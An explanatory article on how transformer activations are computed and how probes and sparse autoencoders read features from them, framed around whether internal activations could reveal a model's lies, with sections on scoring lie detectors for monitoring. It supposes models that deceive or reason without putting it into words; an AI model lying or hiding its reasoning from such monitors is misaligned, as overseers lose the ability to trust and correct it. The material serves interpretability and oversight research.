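# Internally computed features in language model activations and what they reveal

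## Tokens, embeddings and activations in a transformer

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. At every layer, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece. Researchers can record these activations to study what they contain beyond the word itself, and whether that could include a lie.

People can check a model for misbehavior by reading its answers and, in many recent models, the reasoning it writes out beforehand. This may catch less as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and gives this as a reason to inspect activations, the numbers a model computes internally. In 2023, a commenter on an early interpretability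 experiment had already expressed hope of finding deception there. Judging whether this is realistic requires some knowledge of how activations are computed.

### From a sentence to a list of vectors

Nearly all large language models are transformers, the standard architecture according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Before the network processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The sentence "The river bank flooded." might become "The", "river", "bank", "flooded" and the full stop. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, which the model uses to pick out one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of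 thousands in large ones.

The lookup doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets the same embedding in "The river bank flooded" as in "The savings bank failed". The values in the table are learned during training, so the embedding can carry a good deal of information about the word in general, such as that it is usually a noun and has to do with both money and rivers. But it can't show which meaning a particular sentence uses. Some models also add a position embedding to the starting vector, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. In those models, "bank" has a slightly different starting vector as the third token than as the ninth, but that vector still contains nothing about the other words.

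*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token directly from the current token's embedding. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A transformer needs layers to use anything beyond these pair statistics.

### What the layers add

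The model keeps a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, starting with the embedding. Each layer has two parts, attention followed by a feed-forward network, and each part computes a vector and adds it to the residual stream. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. At "bank", one head goes through these steps:

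1. It multiplies the running vector at "bank" by a learned matrix to get a query, and the running vectors at "The", "river" and "bank" by another learned matrix to get a key for each.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up the results). A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, perhaps 0.1 for "The", 0.7 for "river" and 0.2 for "bank".
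3. It multiplies each of the three running vectors by a third matrix to get values, averages the values with those weights, and uses a fourth matrix to turn the average into the vector that it adds at "bank".

With these invented weights, most of what the head adds at "bank" comes from "river". Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from is separable from what it takes. The query and key matrices determine the source positions, while the value and output matrices determine what information the head takes from them and the form in which it arrives.

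An attention head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones, so the choice of which token's activations to read matters as much as the choice of layer. The activations at "bank" cannot depend on "flooded". In the reworded sentence "The bank of the river flooded", they cannot depend on "river" either, so anyone checking whether the model has identified the right meaning of "bank" has to look at a later token.

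The feed-forward layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four for each entry in the residual stream. In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the running vector's entries and passes it through a non-linear function to get a single number. It then multiplies one fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. For this reason, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat each neuron as a fixed vector that the context switches on and off. Attention has already added information from "river" to the running vector at "bank", so a neuron can respond to the two together.

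Since both parts only ever add, the residual stream at any depth is a plain sum:

$$h_t^{(L)} = e(x_t) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the position in the text, $x_t$ is the token at that position and $e(x_t)$ is its embedding. The index $\ell$ runs over the layers from 1 to $L$. $a_t^{(\ell)}$ is the combined output of the attention heads of layer $\ell$ at position $t$, $m_t^{(\ell)}$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward layer at the same position, and $h_t^{(L)}$ is the activation read after layer $L$. If a model uses position embeddings of the kind described above, they are part of the first term. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the same sum for the common "pre-norm" design, in which each part rescales its input before using it. The rescaling changes the values of the individual terms, but the activation is still their sum.

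After the last layer, the model rescales the running vector once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The tokens "flooded", "was" and "collapsed" would each get some probability after "bank". To write text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs again.

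### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that an observer can read from the activations. Most work assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that its strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. This strength is the dot product of the activation with the unit vector in that direction.

Suppose the residual stream had only three entries, and the direction for "land beside water" were $d = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$. After one layer, the sum at "bank" might look like this:

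| Term at "bank" | Vector | Dot product with $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1.0, 0.2, 0.0) | 0.12 |
| Attention output | (0.1, 0.0, 0.9) | 0.72 |
| Feed-forward output | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.38 |
| Residual stream (the sum) | (0.9, 0.3, 1.3) | 1.22 |

The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the reading of 1.22 is the sum of 0.12 from the embedding and 1.10 from the layer. In "The savings bank failed" the embedding would again contribute 0.12, because it is the same vector, so any difference between the two readings must come from the layer.

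A real model needs far more features than its vectors have entries. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) builds on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network fits them in by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works if only a few features are active at a time, since their directions then seldom interfere. Some features may also need more than one dimension. An article in Anthropic's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, treats this as a minor complication because most existing methods would adapt with little change. Representations that were not linear at all would be a much more serious problem.

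Researchers would not need to search for directions if each feature had its own neuron. But Bricken and colleagues described a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and findings like this turned much of the field away from neurons. Work from October and November 2026 finds single neurons more interpretable than those findings suggested. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share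 of neurons and the second is a share of cases. One neuron that Shone and Dunlap examined adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the Gospel writer, so it contributes one concept in two unrelated settings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, cited in the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. Features can still be treated as directions however interpretable neurons turn out to be, because what a neuron adds to the residual stream also lies along a direction.

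### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Someone who already knows which property to look for can train a probe. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a very simple recipe: record the activations of a three-neuron model while it processes texts about cats, average them to get something like (0.8, 0, 0.35), and treat that as the cat direction. An average over cat texts alone also contains whatever all texts have in common, so researchers usually collect examples without the property as well and fit a classifier to tell the two groups apart. A common choice is logistic regression:

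$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is an offset and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the model. With $w = 4d$ and $b = -2.5$, the activation at "bank" from the table gives $4 \times 1.22 - 2.5 = 2.38$, so the estimated probability that the text is about land beside water is about 0.92.

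A probe needs labelled examples, and gaps in those examples limit what it learns. If all the cat texts were about pets, the probe may do badly on zoology texts, where the model might use a somewhat different direction to represent cats.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Bricken and colleagues used this form:

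$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (h - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

The number $f_i(h)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $d_i$, of length one, is the direction of feature $i$, and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation. The weights $w_i$, the offsets $b$ and $c_i$ and the directions $d_i$ all come out of training, which minimises a loss that Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, write compactly as

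$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(h)|$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the active features' strengths multiplied by the constant $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, a reconstruction with a squared error of 0.10 that uses two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.3, has a loss of 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. A perfect reconstruction from twenty features whose strengths add up to 4 has a loss of 0.20, so training favours the less accurate but sparser one. Other designs cap the number of active features directly. Clavié and colleagues, who worked with document-search models, allowed 16 active features per token out of 32,768.

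Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, producing dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. A person or another model proposes a name for each feature only after training, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The loss has no term for lying or any other property of interest, so the autoencoder will learn a direction for lying only if it helps to reconstruct the activations with few active features.

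Some researchers deliberately use a weak method, the sparse autoencoder, to find features in activations. A more powerful algorithm might recover features that are mathematically present but that the model's own layers could not pick out, whereas a sparse autoencoder's encoder is built much like a feed-forward layer. Probes raise the same concern, because a large enough classifier can compute things that the model never did. Researchers use the term "usable information" for the information that a given class of methods can extract.

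### Scoring a detector

A probe returns a score, and someone has to decide which scores count as an alarm. Suppose a probe for lying scores nine answers. The four lies get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five honest answers get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. Four lies and five honest answers make 20 pairs. The lies at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five honest answers, the lie at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the lie at 0.3 scores higher than three. The lie scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

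That number does not depend on a threshold, unlike the false-positive rate (the share of honest answers that the detector wrongly flags) and balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it passes).

| Flag scores above | Lies caught | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 20% | 77.5% |
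| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 40% | 80% |

Balanced accuracy is more informative than plain accuracy when lies are rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers are lies, a detector that never flags anything has 99% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy, the same as random guessing. But the threshold with the best balanced accuracy in the table flags two in five honest answers, which would make it useless for monitoring a model in daily use. Even a false-positive rate of 1% can be too high for that purpose. If 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, a detector with that rate that catches 90% of the lies flags 90 lies and 999 honest answers, so only about 8% of the answers it flags are lies.

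## What follows when a feature is not in the token's embedding

On 8 July 2023, the researcher Logan Riggs posted *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* on the forum LessWrong. The post describes a sparse autoencoder Riggs had trained on a small language model. Riggs wrote it quickly and had not yet compared the results with any baseline. The comment that linked such features to deception appeared under this post.

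### The post and the comment

The model was Pythia-70M, from a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained for interpretability work. Its residual stream has 512 entries. Riggs recorded the stream after layer 2 (the third of six, counting from zero) while the model processed texts of only 25 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of websites, books and code. The autoencoder behind the published examples had about 2,000 features, four times the width of the stream. Riggs also trained dictionaries of one, two and eight times the width. The post's count of more than 3,000 features must include some from these other dictionaries.

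Most features stood for a single word or a small group of words, such as "not" and "'t". The embedding already identifies the word, so the layers don't need to compute these features. A few seemed to depend on context. Riggs found candidate features for German text, for surnames, for titles in capitalised words, for the beginning and end of a text's first sentence, and for posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which start with "Q:" in the Pile. Another, which Riggs called "[word] and [word]", responded to the second word in pairs like "salt and pepper".

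The "[word] and [word]" feature impressed the interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim (StefanHex). Heimersheim argued that nobody can read this feature off the embeddings, so the model "must be actually computing and storing this feature somewhere". Heimersheim found this exciting because deception is not in the embeddings either. Riggs had a similar hope that people might one day use such features to specify traits like honesty and non-deception.

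StefanHex was less sure about the capitalised titles. The tokens " Of" and " of" have separate embeddings. Since " Of" seldom occurs outside titles, its embedding alone could carry most of the feature.

### Comparing the same token in two texts

The claim that the layers must have written such a feature is sound, and a subtraction proves it. Take a token $x$ that occurs in two texts, and call its activations after some layer $h$ and $h'$. Both are sums that start from the same embedding:

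$$h = e(x) + u, \qquad h' = e(x) + u'$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ stand for everything the layers have added at that position in each text. Now apply the same linear readout, with weights $w$ and offset $b$, to both:

$$(w \cdot h + b) - (w \cdot h' + b) = w \cdot (u - u')$$

When the same token appears in two texts, the embedding and the offset cancel in the difference between its two readouts, so the whole difference comes from the layers. Suppose a readout with no offset gives 2.1 at "pepper" in "salt and pepper" and 0.4 at "pepper" in "salt with pepper". If the embedding contributes 0.3 each time, the layers contribute 1.8 in the first text and 0.1 in the second. The gap of 1.7 comes from the layers whatever the embedding contributes.

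A sparse autoencoder computes a feature's strength with a linear readout followed by ReLU, which can shrink the gap between two numbers but never widen it. If the feature's strength differs by 1.7 between the texts, the readout before ReLU differs by at least 1.7, and the layers produced all of that difference. The result is weaker for other non-linear readers. Different outputs still require different activations, so the layers must have added something different in the two texts, but a reading no longer splits cleanly into the embedding's share and the layers' share. The same is true of a reader that rescales each activation to a standard length before applying its weights, because the rescaling can change the embedding's contribution by a different factor in each text.

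A feed-forward layer always returns the same output for the same input, so the first difference between the two running vectors at "pepper" must have come from attention, which brought in information from earlier positions.

Equal readings for a token in two texts don't show that the layers contributed nothing. The layers might add the same useful vector to "pepper" in every text, and subtracting one reading from the other would cancel that vector along with the embedding. A difference between two texts also doesn't mean that the embedding predicts the feature poorly across many texts. A probe given only the embedding of " Of" could predict "title" and usually be right, even if the layers then used the preceding words to improve on that prediction.

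If a model adds a position embedding, the token also needs to be at the same position in both texts. GPT-2, for example, starts from $e(x_t) + p_t$, where $p_t$ is a learned vector for position $t$. If "pepper" is the third token in one text and the tenth in the other, the subtraction leaves an extra term, $w \cdot (p_3 - p_{10})$, that does not come from any layer. Comparing "salt and pepper" with "salt with pepper" avoids this if each word is one token. Pythia has no such term because it encodes position by rotating the queries and keys inside attention, which adds nothing to the starting vector. Any effect of position on its residual stream therefore also comes from the layers.

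### Deleting earlier tokens one at a time

Riggs had a practical version of this comparison, which makes the second text out of the first. Delete one earlier token, run the model again, and see how much the feature's strength at the last token changes:

$$\Delta_i = f(x_1, \dots, x_n) - f(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n), \qquad i < n$$

Here $f$ is the strength of the feature at the last token, $x_n$, and $\Delta_i$ is how much that strength drops when token $i$ is deleted. Since $x_n$ is the same in both runs, a non-zero $\Delta_i$ means that the feature's strength depends on more than the embedding of $x_n$. In GPT-2, deleting a token would also shift the last token one place to the left and change its position vector, so replacing the earlier token would be safer.

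*(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, by Riggs, explains the procedure and studies the neurons in layer 2 of the same model. One feature there responded to the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. In one text, deleting an earlier closing dollar sign lowered the feature's activation on the final dollar sign from 5 to 3.5. In examples Riggs wrote, adding the word "sold" immediately lowered the activation. The feature apparently separates mathematical from financial uses of the same symbol, which a fixed embedding cannot do.

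For the residual-stream features, Riggs reported these results:

| Riggs's label | Deletion | Effect on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | The opening "Q" | Large drop |
| Last name | The first name | Drop of about half |
| [word] and [word] | The word before "and" | Significant drop in some texts |
| Beginning and end of first sentence | The first word | No drop |

Half of the surname reading remains after the first name is deleted, which Riggs took to mean that the model recognises surnames by themselves, only less strongly. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the embedding supplies the remaining half. The layers still process the surname when no first name precedes it, and they may also use other words in the text. The deletion therefore gives a rough lower bound on how much context contributes to the reading in that text, but no upper bound.

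Riggs pointed out that the test can miss a feature when either of two earlier words is enough to switch it on. In "Mr John Smith", perhaps "Mr" and "John" would each mark "Smith" as a surname. Deleting either word alone would then have no effect, although deleting both would. Testing pairs of deletions would catch this case, and it is manageable for a small model, since the last token of a 25-token text has 24 earlier tokens and so 276 pairs. But pair tests would still miss a feature that any one of three words could switch on, and testing every subset of the 24 tokens would mean nearly 17 million combinations.

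Removing words also fails to show that the first-sentence feature depends on context, but for another reason. A word is first in a text only because nothing comes before it, and when that word is removed, the second word becomes the first. Riggs suggested this explanation but had not studied it rigorously. A better test would compare a word at the start of a text with the same word further in. In Pythia, any difference would have to come from the layers.

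Deleting a word can also make a feature seem to depend on that word when it doesn't. The deletion often leaves the text ungrammatical, and the feature may weaken because the text has become odd. The drop would still prove that the layers contribute to the feature.

### Copied and derived features

Another commenter suggested a simpler reading, that the "[word] and [word]" feature could just mean the previous token is "and". The model might have one such feature for every common token, for use by attention heads that detect repeated sequences, and the one for "and" might have turned up first because the word is so frequent.

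If a feature is not in the token's embedding, the layers may have written it just by moving it from another position. Suppose a head in the first layer always attends to the previous position. Ignoring the rescaling of its input, the head adds $W e(x_{t-1})$ at position $t$, where $e(x_{t-1})$ is the previous token's embedding and $W$ combines the head's value and output matrices. A readout with weights $w$ then picks up $w \cdot W e(x_{t-1})$, which is a linear readout of that embedding. A feature that attention only moves between positions is a copied feature, while a derived feature depends on a combination of tokens and is not determined by any one of them.

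Arithmetic shows how different the two are. Consider four equations:

| | ends in 12 | ends in 13 |
|---|---|---|
| **7 + 5 =** | true | false |
| **8 + 5 =** | false | true |

If the layers only copied the first number's embedding to the last position, a linear readout there would be the sum of a score for the first number and a score for the last. Adding the readings for the two true equations gives the sum of the scores for 7, 8, 12 and 13. The two false equations give the same total, so the readout cannot score both true equations above both false ones, whatever its weights. To make truth linearly readable here, the network has to combine the numbers in some way other than a plain sum.

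Riggs agreed that the "[word] and [word]" feature mostly indicates that the previous token is "and". But deleting the word before "and" sometimes had a significant effect, which it shouldn't if that were all the feature meant. Riggs did not know why the earlier word mattered. The feature may represent a pair of things, which would fit the words its direction promotes in the output, "alike" and "respectively". Or the deletions may simply have produced odd texts. Replacing the earlier word with other kinds of words, such as verbs, would help to decide between these explanations.

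Even features that come out of a feed-forward layer can involve less computation than one might expect. In *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman (2023) could model a large fraction of these features as linear functions of features in the residual stream, despite the non-linear step in between. Such a feature may combine several sources, but it is close to a weighted sum of features already in the stream.

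The distinction between copied and internally computed features matters for detecting deception because an observer may learn nothing from a copied feature that isn't already in the transcript. For example, anyone can read the text to see that the previous word is "and".

### Directions, labels and use

A difference between two readings doesn't show that the model has a dedicated direction for the property. If two activations differ, their readings differ for any weights $w$, even random ones, unless $w$ is exactly perpendicular to the difference between the activations.

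Riggs trained two dictionaries separately and was most confident in features that had nearly the same direction in both, reasoning that there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right. This rules out accidents of a single training run. But two autoencoders trained on similar texts would also learn the same patterns from those texts, whether or not the model uses those patterns as units. StefanHex raises a similar worry in *StefanHex's Shortform*. StefanHex had thought that an autoencoder's ability to compress 512 dimensions into about 100 active features was fairly solid evidence for sparse features, but then asks whether the autoencoder might only be sorting the dataset into clusters.

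In May 2023, Anthropic's researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that nothing had yet persuaded them that sparse features were the "fundamental truth" of a model. The features might be a convenient way of looking at the model that shows some things and hides others. When Bricken and colleagues later trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights, they still got many features that responded to single tokens, such as "span" and "file". Most of Riggs's features also responded to single tokens, so their clarity is weak evidence about anything Pythia had learned. Researchers also partly choose the number of features. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, hosts an autoencoder with 32,768 of them for the same layer of a close variant of Pythia-70M, about 16 times as many as the dictionary in Riggs's examples.

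Labeling features is a separate problem. One reader, after some thought, changed a feature's label from "[word] and [word]" to "the previous token is and". Riggs was unsure of the labels for German text and for the first sentence, and put question marks after them. Examples of strong activation can mislead, so Riggs also sampled texts in which the dollar-sign feature activated weakly. In one, about a 100-billion-dollar tariff, the activation was 0.14. Riggs wondered whether the feature responded to money as well as mathematics, and wrote more examples to test this.

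*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, posted in September 2023, tested labels more systematically in Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. It used a procedure from OpenAI in which a language model proposes a label for a feature, and the label is scored on how well it predicts where the feature is active. A high score supports the label only on texts like those in the test.

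The model may never use information that an observer can read from its activations. Later layers could be unaffected by a vector that earlier layers wrote, or respond only to some other part of it. Testing this requires a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes the activation and measures the effect on the output. Riggs did this for the capitalised titles by subtracting the feature's direction, multiplied by its strength, from the activation. The log-probability of " Of" as the next word in a title fell by 4, which makes the word about 55 times less likely if the logarithm is natural. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, but StefanHex had thought this particular feature might sit mostly in the embedding. For "[word] and [word]", Riggs gave only the deletion results and the list of promoted words. The list comes from multiplying the direction by the unembedding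 matrix, so it shows which words the direction would promote if it reached the output unchanged, but three more layers still had to process it.

### From "and" to deception

Deception is an example of a feature that is not in the token's embedding. The token "Yes" has the same embedding in an honest answer and in a lie, so if a linear readout of the activations at "Yes" separates the two, the model's layers computed the difference.

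But the proof assumes a readout that differs, and a feature's absence from the embeddings does not guarantee that such a readout exists. For example, the embedding of a text's last token does not contain whether the number of letters so far is prime. Pythia's activations presumably don't contain it either, since it would hardly ever help to predict the next word. Nearly every property of a text longer than one token is absent from the embeddings in this sense, including many that would be useless to any model.

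A probe that separates lies from honest answers might also be detecting a copied feature. If the lies all follow an instruction to deceive and the honest answers don't, attention can copy information about the word "deceive" to the model's answer, "Yes". The probe would then do well even if the model didn't represent its answer as false, but it would fail on a lie that nobody had asked for. Tests of a probe for lying have to rule out this explanation.

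Riggs's post therefore added fairly modest support to the case for optimism. It showed that a method without labels could recover some features that depend on context, not just features for individual words. As Riggs acknowledged, the method is more likely to find features that are frequent in the data or important for reconstructing the activations, and a direction for deception could easily be neither in a sample of ordinary documents. The texts were also only 25 tokens long and written by people, so Pythia was predicting their next words rather than giving answers of its own that could be deceptive.

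## Measuring what the network adds to the token

A language model with fixed weights computes its activations from the input text and nothing else. It is therefore puzzling that the layers can add anything. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data never increases the information they contain about something else:

$$I(t(X);\,Y)\ \le\ I(X;\,Y)$$

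Here $X$ is the text, $Y$ is a property such as the truth of a statement in it, and $t$ is any computation on the text, such as running the model's first ten layers. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The embeddings already identify every token, so the layers can't add any information to what the embeddings contain together. By this measure, the text contains even the model's unspoken beliefs, because anyone with the weights could work them out by running the model.

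Attention can increase the information at a single position by copying it from another, as when it brings information about "river" to "bank". Mutual information can therefore increase when a feature is only copied, but it doesn't change when a layer derives something new from tokens whose information has already reached the position.

### Information that a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A message encrypted with a known public key contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because such an observer could recover the plain text. Any real reader can predict far more from the plain text. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any in the classical sense.

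Their definition starts from a predictive family $\mathcal V$, the set of readers that the observer may choose from, such as all linear probes. Each reader $f$ takes an input $x$ and gives a probability to every possible value $y$ of the property:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

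The term in square brackets is the reader's loss on one example. It is 1 bit if the reader gave the correct answer a probability of 0.5, and about 0.15 bits if it gave 0.9. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that readers in the family can reach or approach. $\varnothing$ means that the reader sees no input, so $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the loss of the best constant guess. Usable information, $I_{\mathcal V}$, is how much the loss falls when the reader sees the input. It is never negative, because the definition requires that a reader can ignore the input.

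If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, which can overstate how useful a representation is. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of assigning a different whole number to every sentence. These numbers would have the same mutual information with any property of the sentences as a language model's activations do, but they would be far less useful.

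The exclusive or (XOR) of two random bits shows what a layer can add. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent coin flips, and let the label be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Together they carry 1 bit of information about the label, but each flip alone carries 0 bits. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses XOR as the standard example of information that exists only in a combination.

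A linear reader gets nothing from the pair, for the same reason that a linear readout could not separate the true and false equations in the previous section. Its score is $s(a,b)=w_1a+w_2b+c$, which a softmax turns into a probability for the label 1. Whatever the weights,

$$s(0,0)+s(1,1)=s(0,1)+s(1,0)$$

These totals are always equal, and a confident error raises the loss more than a confident correct answer lowers it, so the best strategy is to answer 0.5 every time. The loss is then 1 bit, the same as without any input.

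If the reader also receives the product $ab$, it can compute the label as $a+b-2ab$. The score $10(a+b-2ab)-5$ is then $+5$ when the bits differ and $-5$ when they are equal. This reduces the loss to about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. One neuron can supply the product, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

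Suppose that the bits are consecutive tokens and that the reader sees only the activation at $b$:

| Available at the position of $b$ | Mutual information with the label | Usable by a linear reader |
|---|---|---|
| $b$, from the embedding | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| $a$ and $b$, after attention copies $a$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| $a$, $b$ and $ab$, after one neuron | 1 bit | 1 bit |

These numbers depend on the choice of readers. A probe with its own hidden layer could compute $ab$ and would find 1 bit as soon as attention had copied $a$. Even a linear probe can do some combining. The score $10(a+b)-15$ is positive only when both bits are 1, so a linear probe for "both" would succeed on two copied bits that the network had never combined.

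In practice, researchers train a probe to find a good reader and measure its loss on new examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks with more examples and grows with the complexity of the family. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the estimate assumes the new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A measurement on one collection of texts may therefore not hold for another.

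### Holding the embedding constant

To find out what the layers add, researchers often train one probe on the activations and another on a baseline such as the token's embedding, then subtract:

$$\mathrm{Perf}(\phi(X))-\mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

Here $\phi(X)$ is the activation, $B$ is the embedding, and Perf is a score such as accuracy. Hewitt and colleagues explain how this subtraction can mislead. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the embedding predicts it well. Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only where it differs from the word's usual one. If the usual part of speech is right for 90 of 100 words, a probe on the embedding scores 90%. A probe on the layer gets the 10 exceptions right and perhaps guesses another 30 correctly, for a score of 40%. The subtraction gives −50 points, although the layer encodes the information that the embedding lacks.

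Their method, conditional probing, gives the embedding to both probes:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\,\phi(X)])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;\,\mathbf 0])$$

The square brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, and $\mathbf 0$ is a vector of zeros that takes the place of the activation. In the example, the probe with both inputs can reach 100% and the one with the embedding alone 90%, so the layer adds 10 points. If Perf is the negative of the loss defined above, the difference estimates conditional usable information:

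$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi(X)\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,\phi(X))$$

This fits the residual stream well because $h=e+u$, where $u$ is again what the layers have added. Any weighted sum of $e$ and $h$ is therefore also a weighted sum of $e$ and $u$, so a linear probe given $e$ and $h$ can do exactly what it could do given $e$ and $u$.

Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on two older models, using linear probes with a softmax. ELMo, from 2018, has an embedding layer that ignores context and two further layers that process the text in both directions. The table gives the results in bits:

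| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (finer tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The layers add about 0.2 bits on parts of speech, which the word mostly determines, but about one bit on grammatical relations such as subject and object. Earlier work had found more syntactic information in layer 1 than in layer 2. Holding the embedding constant reduces that gap from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for the 17 coarse tags. Differences this small are close to the noise. For sentiment in layer 1, the conditional figure is 0.17 bits and the figure from subtraction is 0.18, although in theory the conditional figure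 can't be lower, because a probe with both inputs could ignore the embedding.

In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers, information about parts of speech appears to fade in the later layers when measured by subtraction. Conditional probing shows that the part the embedding doesn't supply persists much deeper, and that only the part already in the embedding fades. For named entities and sentiment, both methods give the same pattern across layers.

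Conditional probing doesn't separate derived features from copied ones. If attention copies the previous word to a position and the property can be read from that word, the activation will add usable information without any further computation. Including the earlier tokens' embeddings in the baseline would remove from the measured gain what a linear probe can read from copies. In the XOR example, the neuron that computes $ab$ would still add the whole bit to a baseline of $a$ and $b$.

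### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe has learned a task that the network never solved. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. Nothing in the grammar of a sentence helps to predict such tags, and a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On ELMo's layer 1 they found:

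| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 neurons gains a tenth of a point of accuracy on the real tags and more than 21 points on the random ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which was the most popular way to constrain probes, randomly disables parts of the probe during training. It did not consistently help.

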